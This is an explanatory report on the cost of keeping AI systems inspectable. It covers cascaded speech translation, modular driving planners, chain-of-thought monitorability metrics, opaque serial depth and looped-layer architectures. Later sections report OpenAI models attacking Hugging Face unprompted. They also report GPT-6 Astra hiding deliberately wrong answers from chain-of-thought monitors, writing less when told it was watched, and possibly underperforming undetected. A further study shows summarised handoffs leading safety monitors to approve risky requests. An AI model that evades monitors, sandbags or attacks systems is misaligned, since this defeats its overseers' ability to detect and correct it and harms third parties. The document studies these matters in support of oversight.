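Adding a synthesiser to a cascade creates another handoff where quality can be lost. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-Omni with two cascades on FLEURS. For translation into English, the text scores were close, at 0.880 for Qwen3-Omni and 0.861 and 0.852 for the cascades. For translation out of English, Qwen3-Omni scored 4.32 on an automatic estimate of how natural the speech sounded, compared with 3.65 for another end-to-end model and 2.66 and 2.41 for the cascades.

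The gap in naturalness is much larger, but it may partly reflect the choice of synthesisers, since the systems did not share components. A developer could install a better synthesiser and keep the other components, but this would not restore a tone of voice lost when the speech was converted to text. An end-to-end design may not be enough to convey tone either. In *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026), even the best entry scored 1.2 points below humans on a 5-point scale for conveying what speakers meant by how they spoke.

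Some specialists still choose cascades for live translation into text. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) gives three reasons for using one in a research competition: cascades had performed best the year before, they had done well in Papi and colleagues' tests, and the team could choose each component freely. The team also hoped to learn which components would work best in a later direct model.

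### Driving by stages

Traditional self-driving software perceives the scene, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and controls the car in separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that this can go wrong when engineers tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with planning, or produce predictions that the planner can't use well. A detector could score the same for detecting a parked car far behind as for detecting a child stepping off the kerb ahead.

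UniAD and VAD, two early planning-oriented networks, kept the stages but trained them together to improve the final plan. UniAD builds a top-down representation of the surroundings, and its perception, prediction and planning stages exchange learned numerical features instead of a simple list of objects and positions. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), such features preserve more of the scene and limit the build-up of errors.

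*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places UniAD, which is usually called end-to-end, close to the hybrid category because developers also train each of its intermediate stages on a separate task. Engineers can inspect the list of objects UniAD detects, but its planner works from numerical features that may contain information missing from that list. A correct list is therefore weaker evidence about the plan than it would be in a modular system.

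A narrow interface between perception and planning can improve performance. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the perception stage's output before the planner received it made driving substantially more robust in simulation. The compression may help by removing details that the planner would otherwise learn to rely on by mistake.

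### Why a good driving score can mislead

Researchers test planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, they replay a recorded human drive and measure how close the planner's proposed path comes to the human's, but the proposals don't affect the drive. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator, and each action changes the input it receives next.

Suppose a planner drifts 20 cm to the left of the human path every half-second. In the open-loop test, the car is reset to the human path each time, so the error stays at 20 cm. In the closed-loop test, the car is not reset, so the errors add up, and after five seconds it could be two metres to the left and in another lane. The planner's training data may also not include that position, which makes another mistake more likely.

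In early open-loop tests, a planner could score well while making little use of its cameras, because cars mostly continue what they are doing. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, the car's own speed, acceleration and heading dominated the models' predictions. Most entries in the nuPlan competition did well in the open-loop test, but scores dropped significantly when the organisers added closed-loop tests, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

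Newer open-loop measures are better at predicting closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared planners' rankings on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. For the eight planners with complete data, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some planners still ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Very cautious ones did well on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time. NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop success. Closed-loop tests can also mislead, and *Comfortably Stuck* covers pitfalls in Bench2Drive's procedure.

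A single overall score may hide differences that matter when choosing between planners. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two end-to-end planners in closed-loop simulations of highway work zones. The higher-scoring planner scored about 0.65 overall, only 0.02 more than the other. But one planner completed more of its routes by driving aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions for the distance it covered.

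Hybrid designs add separate checks to a learned planner. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a method that leaves the planner unchanged, adjusts its proposed path, tests whether the path is feasible and intervenes if necessary. The paper reports better closed-loop behaviour without further training, but warns that runtime checks inherit the limits of the learned predictions they use. If the planner misses a cyclist and the check relies on the planner's representation of the scene, the check could approve a path that hits the cyclist.

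None of these experiments measures how much modular design reduces driving performance. *WorkIng* compared two end-to-end planners, and the hybrid study added checks to a learned planner. An estimate would require testing a fully modular planner and an end-to-end one in closed loop on the same roads, with the same sensors, training data and computing power.

### Readable handoffs that lose a warning

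Even when every stage writes plain English, the text may leave out what the next stage needs. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied this in a pipeline for approving requests, such as giving a contractor access to company data. The original note included a claim that the action was authorised and marked the claim as unverified. A summariser shortened the note, a memory module shortened it again, and a safety monitor then decided whether to approve the action.

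Hu wrote 40 requests that would be risky without proper authorisation and 16 safe ones. The table shows the average probability of approving the risky requests and rejecting the safe ones, first when the monitor read the marked note and then when it read the shortened version:

| Monitor | Risky approved, marked note | Risky approved, after handoffs | Safe rejected, marked note | Safe rejected, after handoffs |
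|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Even with the warning, the monitors were poor at telling risky requests from safe ones, and they rejected about half or more of the safe ones. Losing the warning made them approve nearly all the safe requests and many of the risky ones. A developer who tracked only complaints about rejected requests would have thought the shorter notes were an improvement.

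Information theory explains why a later stage cannot repair such a loss by itself. Let $U$ be whether anyone verified the authorisation, $N_0$ the original note, $N_1$ the summary and $N_2$ the stored version. If each stage sees only the text from the previous one, then

$$I(U;N_0) \ge I(U;N_1) \ge I(U;N_2).$$

Here $I$ is the same measure of shared information that Billa used for tone of voice. It can't rise at a handoff. When Hu tested components separately, summarisers lost the warning completely in 10–13% of outputs, and memory modules did so in 36–90%. If these losses were independent, at least part of the warning would remain after both stages in 9–58% of cases.

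A more faithful summariser kept some wording about verification in 98% of cases, compared with 59% for the first summariser, but the monitors still approved risky requests with a probability of 0.43–0.48. The new summariser tended to write that the action was authorised and then add in a separate final sentence that verification was not available, so the warning was no longer clearly attached to the claim.

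Hu also told the monitors to reject any authorisation that nobody had verified. This removed the effect in two models, made it worse in a smaller one and led Llama to reject many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field that travels with the claim, so the monitor can read it directly. Software could then reject any message without that field. Hu did not build or test a complete system like this.

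The pipeline experiment used small models and requests that Hu wrote, so the exact probabilities may not apply to commercial products. But two larger commercial services showed similar weaknesses when Hu removed the warning from the note. Approval of risky requests rose from 0.06 to 0.99 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.48 to nearly 1 for GPT-4o-mini.

A person could have caught the failure by comparing the original note with the summary. Someone who read only the last handoff would have been in the same position as the monitor. Inspecting a pipeline therefore means checking each stage's output against its input, which takes time or money, as it did with the clinical notes.

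### Does the price change as models improve?

Pipelines lose little performance relative to end-to-end models when the intermediate text contains nearly everything the task needs, as in translating clear speech into writing. They lose more when they have to work in noise or produce natural speech. They may also lose more in driving, because the planner must respond continually to the scene, but the available tests have not established this.

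Using stages seems to improve results less as models get better. On AGIEval, traceable roles added 33 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32 for Claude and only 1 for Gemini, although Gemini's score of 92% left little room for improvement. Three rounds of checking and revision added 48 points to the acceptance rate of the small clinical model and 24 to GPT-4.1's. If each extra call costs about the same while the gain shrinks, companies will eventually drop stages unless they have another reason to keep them, such as being able to inspect the work.

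Direct speech models are also catching up. In *Cascades Still Outperform SpeechLLMs in Translation, Study Finds*, an article about Papi and colleagues' research, Slator reported that Voxtral was the only direct model that consistently approached the best cascades. Papi and colleagues add Qwen3-Omni in the current version of their research. Pareras and colleagues' results suggest that more examples of translated speech could improve direct models further.

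But a cascade can use better language models too. In Papi and colleagues' tests on FLEURS from English, the weak speech model OWSM scored 51.7 when it translated by itself and 91.8 when it served as the recogniser for Aya. Progress in language models can therefore improve both designs and leave the gap between them unchanged. That would support Drexler's expectation that separate services can keep up, at least for tasks where text is an adequate interface. Gwern's prediction of a growing loss would be more likely to hold where new abilities depend on information that the interface leaves out. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to repeat the comparison between Qwen3-Omni and its matching cascades with each new generation of models.

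## Experiments on models kept readable inside

A single reasoning model has no separate stages to inspect. How much of its reasoning appears in its chain of thought depends partly on the size, training and architecture its developer chooses. Researchers have begun to measure how much performance models lose when that reasoning is kept visible.

### Scoring what a monitor can predict

In its December 2025 study, OpenAI defined monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor in these tests is another language model. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments in total, of three types:

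- **Intervention.** Researchers change something about the task, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the chain of thought that the change affected the model's behaviour.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
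- **Outcome property.** Researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats the test that grades it. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating programs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while tossing a coin scores 0.25. If only 5% of programs cheat, a monitor that clears everything is right 95% of the time but scores zero because it catches no cheating.

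In intervention tests, a model's answer can change by chance even if the hint had no effect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and a filter that makes the scores less sensitive to this noise.

The models OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor in most environments, and easier when they reasoned at greater length. But scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect a model reasoning about how to please the user. A good average can therefore hide very poor results in one environment.

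Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a language model to grade the written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). This is simpler than tests that require researchers to create or detect misbehaviour. But legible and complete reasoning is not necessarily the reasoning that produced the answer, and Emmons and colleagues present their method as an addition to tougher tests.

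### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI also wanted to know whether larger models are harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing anything down. But a very small model may not use its chain of thought well, which could also make it hard to monitor.

OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest of which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It then trained each model on the same maths, science and coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. OpenAI ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability. It measured capability by the average score on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), AIME 2025 (a maths competition) and CodeForces (programming contests).

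The results suggest that a developer planning to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at high effort. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computing. The following invented figures show how the trade works:

| Choice | Tokens written | Price per million tokens | Total cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1.0 million | \$10 | \$10 | 60% |
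| Small model, high effort | 8.0 million | \$2 | \$16 | 60% |
| Large model, more effort | 1.6 million | \$10 | \$16 | 62% |

The small model costs \$6 more for the same performance, or performs two percentage points worse for the same money. Modularity can have either drawback, and OpenAI calls both a "monitorability tax." In OpenAI's own results, monitorability improved greatly in exchange for a small loss of capability.

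OpenAI did not count waiting time. In the example, the small model writes eight times as many tokens, so even if it writes each one three times as fast, the user waits 2.7 times as long. The delay hardly matters for an overnight coding job, but it could make a voice assistant unusable.

The size of the tax is also uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium model was noticeably out of line with the others, possibly by chance. The capability tests also covered the same subjects as the training. Developers can make the trade only up to the level of capability that the smaller model can reach. If a customer's task is too hard for the smaller model however long it reasons, the developer has to choose between the sale and the better monitorability.

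A cheaper approach is to ask the model questions after it has answered, such as whether it made meaningful use of a hint. The model reasons again before replying, which gives the monitor more to read. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this generally improved monitoring, especially for models that had first run at low effort. The developer can also limit the questions to suspicious answers. If those make up 2% of all answers, and each round of questions costs as much as the original answer, the total cost rises by 2%, compared with 60% for switching to the small model in the example.

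### Why the tax may grow

In November 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up on how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. As proxies, it used a model's performance without a chain of thought and its controllability, which is how far the model can deliberately shape its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. When OpenAI studied controllability in March 2026, it still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

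Lower perplexity, meanwhile, improves reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining works by reducing perplexity, so a developer can't easily avoid the side effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without written reasoning, and asks leading developers to publish both figures, as OpenAI has done.

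This could raise the tax. For example, if a problem takes 20 steps in sequence, a model that can do five steps between written results has to write down at least three intermediate results before it answers. A model that can do ten steps has to write down at least one, and a model that can do 20 need not write any. A developer that wants to see all three intermediate results must use the weakest model, and it gives up more capability as the best model improves. Gwern similarly predicted that the loss from keeping systems checkable would grow with progress.

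However, customers also bring harder problems to better models. A model that can do 20 steps without writing anything down still has to write at least four intermediate results for a 100-step problem. The tax could rise on routine work and stay low on the hardest tasks. Korbak and colleagues based their case for monitoring on hard tasks, arguing that the most severe risks are likely to involve sophisticated planning and reasoning. Nobody knows whether dangerous tasks will stay too hard for models to do without writing out their reasoning.

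OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are already weakening.

Training may offset some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a stage after normal training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward uses mutual information, the measure that Billa applied to tone of voice. The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of misbehaviour. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, which earlier training had made less monitorable. If this works on leading models, developers could bear part of the tax once, during training, instead of with every answer.

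### Counting the steps between readable words

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much reasoning an architecture allows a model to do without writing it down. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable point and the next.

They first break the network down into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up. For a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, the first layer takes 2 steps, the second 4 and the output 3, for a total depth of 9.

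Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding this circuit is probably impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from the network as built. For Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every input and output token as readable, they obtained:

| Model | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
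| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of text it can read adds just 20 steps. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary models. So developers can make a model bigger or reduce the compute it uses per token without adding much room for unwritten reasoning.

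Some architectures, such as those with a continuous latent chain of thought, would add far more. In these, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer instead of turning it into a word. If nobody can read those states, the separate stretches of computation join into one. A model as deep as Gemma 3 27B that did this 1,000 times in a row would have a bound of nearly 12 million.

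The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises all of it in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's depth at 23,571 if people can understand what passes between rounds, only 1.1 times the figure for a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they can't, the depth is roughly 48 times as great in the worst case, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

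Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a rule for deciding. An intermediate output counts as readable if:

- the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code
- developers have not added new kinds of output, such as raw internal states
- developers have not changed the model to treat the output as some other kind of data.

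By this standard, depth has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers.

The rule is based on the design and training method, so a developer can apply it before training begins, when the architecture is still easy to change. A customer or regulator could also write a maximum depth into a standard. But a model could meet that standard and still produce a chain of thought that nobody can follow, because the rule doesn't account for how ordinary reinforcement learning affects the text. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

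### Using the same layers twice

Recurrent depth increases computation per word without adding parameters. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka explains it using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 blocks of layers. Text passes through the whole sequence of 22 blocks twice, for a total of 44 block passes.

The main saving is in stored parameters. About a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion are in its input and output layers, which leaves about 2.25 billion in the blocks. A model of the same width with 44 separate blocks would need 4.5 billion for the blocks and 5.25 billion in total. It would do about the same computation per word as Nanbeige and need the same memory for earlier words. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing that memory between the two passes, but performance fell. A third pass improved performance only slightly and made training slower and less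 stable.

Reusing layers helps with some tasks more than others. According to Raschka, *Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that reuse hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its results on multi-step maths problems. This makes sense, because storing facts takes parameters, while working through a problem takes successive operations. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats four middle blocks as many times as the user chooses. Counting repeats, each word passes through 36 blocks with 8 repetitions and 132 with 32. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, mostly levelled off after about eight repetitions, but scores on GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (programming) kept improving.

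These experiments do not show whether the extra computing would have been better spent on an ordinary model. *SMELT* (2026), which Raschka also summarises, compared looped and ordinary models with the same computing per word, total parameters and memory for earlier words. The looped models used the middle half of their blocks twice, and were made narrower to offset the extra computing. The researchers fitted curves to the results and estimated that looping reached the same prediction error with 6.8–18% less training compute. A developer that refused to use looping would therefore need about 7–22% more. The extra compute could cost a leading developer a large sum, but the increase is small compared with some of the penalties in the electricity studies.

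It is less clear whether refusing to loop layers would make a model much more readable. Using every block twice at most roughly doubles the opaque depth, and the model still writes a chain of thought. Raschka doubts that looping hides much reasoning. He points out that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar results, and asks whether that makes Sol so much less interpretable. OpenAI's 2025 experiment suggests that Sol might be, since smaller models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor at equal capability. If so, the problem comes from any increase in computation per word, whether the developer loops existing layers or adds new ones.

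Designs that carry unread states from one word to the next raise a more serious concern. The "full-bandwidth transformer", proposed in August 2026, combines each newly written word with the model's final internal state from the previous step. Sheffield and colleagues warn that such designs could greatly increase opaque depth, because the unread states can build on one another through the whole text. The measured benefit is small so far. Raschka reports that a 1-billion-parameter version wrote shorter solutions to maths problems without losing accuracy, but the solutions were no longer shorter after the model learned to follow instructions. The researchers also did not test whether adding ordinary layers would have had the same effect. This evidence suggests that a developer would lose little by avoiding the design, although a larger experiment could change that.

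### Networks with most connections removed

Another way to make a model readable is to simplify its computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights (the numbers that connect one unit to another) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each simple task, the researchers then removed every part of the model the task did not need, leaving a small circuit they could study by hand.

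One task was to close a quoted string in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. A person can check this whole procedure, whereas a chain of thought may not reflect how the model actually worked.

Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar capability. Making weights sparser simplified the circuits but reduced capability, and making the model larger improved this trade-off. However, the researchers struggled to keep circuits simple once a model had more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than commercial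 models use.

Some of this overhead may arise because the technique is young and runs on chips designed for dense networks, so it could fall, as the overhead of microkernels did after Liedtke's redesign. But even a hundredfold improvement would leave sparse models up to ten times as expensive as dense ones. Gao and colleagues also reported early work on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones. If this works, a developer could sell the dense model and pay for the sparse one only as a research tool.

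### Simple credit models and targeted explanations

Lenders face a similar choice when they predict who will repay a loan. A regulator can read a short scoring formula in full, but a complex model may predict better. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess study whether a regulator should limit lenders to models simple enough to be fully transparent.

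In their theory, the lender's aims differ somewhat from the regulator's, and the regulator can learn only a limited amount about a complex model. Suppose a simple model produces \$90m of benefits a year and a complex one \$100m, but the complex one also lets the lender hide practices that do \$4m of harm. Allowing the complex model is still better by \$6m. If the hidden harm is \$15m, the complex model is worth only \$85m, and the regulator should insist on the simple one unless it can find and prevent enough of the harm. An explanation that helps it prevent \$3m of harm would raise the complex model's value to \$88m, still below the simple model's \$90m, while one that helps it prevent \$12m would raise it to \$97m.

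Blattner and colleagues argue that the type of explanation makes this difference. Standard tools describe a model's average behaviour, such as which facts about borrowers matter most overall. A lender could satisfy a regulator on that measure while treating one group badly. A targeted explanation addresses the suspected problem, for example by identifying which facts cause the model to refuse more applicants from one racial group than from another. When the researchers applied their theory to consumer lending, complex models regulated through targeted explanations worked better for both lender and regulator than simple, transparent models did.

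This is a good argument against requiring complete readability when a regulator knows which harm to look for. A credit regulator usually does, and can compare a model's predictions with years of repayment records. The overseer of an AI agent that can act in many different ways may not know what to test for, but reading the agent's reasoning can reveal problems nobody anticipated. Targeted explanations are therefore a better substitute for readable reasoning in lending than in overseeing such agents.

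## What AI developers and their customers have done

Developers of self-driving cars had to choose between readable stages and a single trained network before chatbot developers did. Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye chose different designs, and each has publicly explained its decision.

### Three designs for self-driving cars

Tesla went furthest towards an end-to-end model. Its older software for city streets used neural networks to recognise objects but relied heavily on hand-written code to decide how to respond. Version 12, which Tesla released widely in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code with one network trained on video clips, according to the release notes.

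Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the company's reasons in October 2025. One was that engineers struggle to write down the trade-offs a driver makes. A car approaching a large puddle can drive through it or briefly enter the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on the puddle, the traffic and how far ahead the road is clear. Another was that the interface between perception and planning loses information. The right path may depend on whether birds at the roadside are about to cross or will stay where they are, which a list of objects and positions may not show. Elluswamy added that the network can still produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. These help engineers find faults but, as with UniAD's list of objects, the planned path need not depend on them.

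Waymo described a hybrid design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). It trains its system as a whole, and the components exchange learned numerical features. But they also produce a structured description of the scene, including objects and road layout, and a separate layer on the car checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo mostly cited safety and testing as its reasons. Engineers can check the structured description while the car is driving, and simulations can use it without generating every camera image.

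Waymo's researchers had also built a more purely end-to-end model, EMMA, in 2024. It did well on several driving benchmarks, but cost and missing sensor data were also obstacles, because it needed a lot of computing, did not use lidar or radar, and could process only a few camera frames at a time.

Mobileye, which supplies carmakers, has made the most explicit case for building systems from separate parts. Its co-founder Amnon Shashua and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, argued in a 2016 paper that when a system must be extremely accurate, training it end to end can require exponentially more examples than training it with meaningful intermediate stages. They proved this for specific constructed cases, so the proof does not show how much data a real car needs.

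Mobileye also argues that using two separate sensing systems reduces the testing needed for validation. Suppose a camera system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and so does a separate system that uses radar and lidar. If the errors are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. A company could then test each system for tens of thousands of hours instead of testing the whole car for hundreds of millions. But if just 1% of the errors have a common cause, such as heavy snow, both systems will fail together about once in a million hours. The reduction in testing therefore depends on the errors being independent, which is hard to test.

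Liability may explain part of the difference between the companies. Waymo operates cars with nobody at the wheel, so it can expect to pay for the crashes they cause. Tesla built version 12 for customers who had to supervise it, which left much of the responsibility with the driver. When Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in each car. If liability is part of the reason, Tesla should want more independent checks as it removes those employees. None of the three companies has published a test of its own system with and without readable stages, so their explanations are evidence only of what they believed.

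### A leak about OpenAI's Astra

The choice between performance and inspectability became controversial for language models on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, reported that a new technique, recurrent depth (or looped layers), had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking.

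The news was more alarming because in July several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who worked on that investigation, as writing that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

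*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They thought other companies were likely to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how a model reasoned.

About four hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Some critics were relieved. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true" but called the clarification "great news", according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the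 episode.

Greenblatt still wanted to know whether OpenAI could increase the depth later. A developer might train a model to use many loops, release it with only a few, and raise the number when a competitor caught up. Adding layers to an ordinary model, by contrast, requires more training. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that one small research model, trained mostly with fewer loops, could make use of 64. However, the largest looped model the post mentions uses only two, and some experiments became unstable at higher numbers. It is therefore uncertain whether a leading developer would gain much by adding loops after training.

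### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its own test results on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists, among the most important facts about the launch, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also contains tests by the UK's AISI:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its chain of thought (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
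| Follows such instructions (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without a chain of thought (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor detects from the chain of thought, when the model has orders to hide them | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The first two rows matter because a model that can control its written reasoning could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. In one test, OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. The third row measures problems by how long people take to solve them. If a model can do half an hour of human work without writing anything down, a monitor has little to read.

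In ordinary use, Astra was harder to monitor mostly because its chains of thought were shorter and often omitted the evidence a monitor needed. In several tests, the gap in monitorability closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought. So the drop came partly from brevity, which customers like because they get an answer sooner and pay for fewer tokens.

Astra also wrote less when told that a monitor was reading. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy system and, in one version of the test, mentioned that a monitor could see only its chain of thought, but did not tell it to hide anything. The monitor caught every successful attack in the version without that message. When the message was included, the monitor missed some successful attacks, and a few successful attacks involved no written reasoning at all.

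Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better, catching every successful attack on the decoy and nearly every attempt to sabotage OpenAI's code. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor in practice, and it added one to all public use of Astra that involves tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost". But deliberate underperformance leaves no suspicious action to catch, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming.

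OpenAI found some reassurance in another test, in which Astra could not solve hard maths problems while hiding the working from a monitor. This suggested that the model could evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a plotter can keep a useful notebook with nothing incriminating in it, such as a list of train times. A model could similarly write down the harmless part of a plan and keep the rest in its activations. The maths test does not rule this out, because its monitor was looking for any irrelevant maths at all.

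### How much did the new architecture matter?

OpenAI's researchers blamed the decline on Astra's greater intelligence. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the launch, gives three causes. Models do much more without written reasoning as pretraining improves, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, so private reasoning is harder to keep separate from supervised text.

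*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that these causes do not explain the whole drop. By its estimate, Astra's general ability should give it a maths horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without a chain of thought, but AISI's figure was more than three times the top of that range. AISI warned, however, that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside estimate, puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A horizon of 8 minutes would be within the range expected from Astra's general ability and would leave nothing more to explain.

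Another outside test supports the same conclusion as AISI's. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a task in which models track the value of a variable through a series of sums without writing anything down. The longest series that Astra could follow half the time was about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. This is surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, but the paper accepts that it proves nothing by itself. Better training could teach a model to make fuller use of the same depth.

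Even doubling the number of layers may have a substantial effect. In experiments on open models, multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubled the length of problem a model could solve without writing out its steps. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase the length about sixfold. The researchers were not confident in the exact figure, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The comparison also has no public baseline, because OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4.

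OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning is consistent with Pachocki's earlier statement that the decline would happen even without such changes, since he did not say that they have no effect. But OpenAI has not published a comparison between Astra and an otherwise identical model without the loops, which would settle the matter.

### Did competition cause it?

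OpenAI had a commercial reason to use recurrent depth. Hashim explains that the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, and Kahn reports that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. In the two-firm game, these customers increase $g$, the sales a firm gains by giving up some inspectability.

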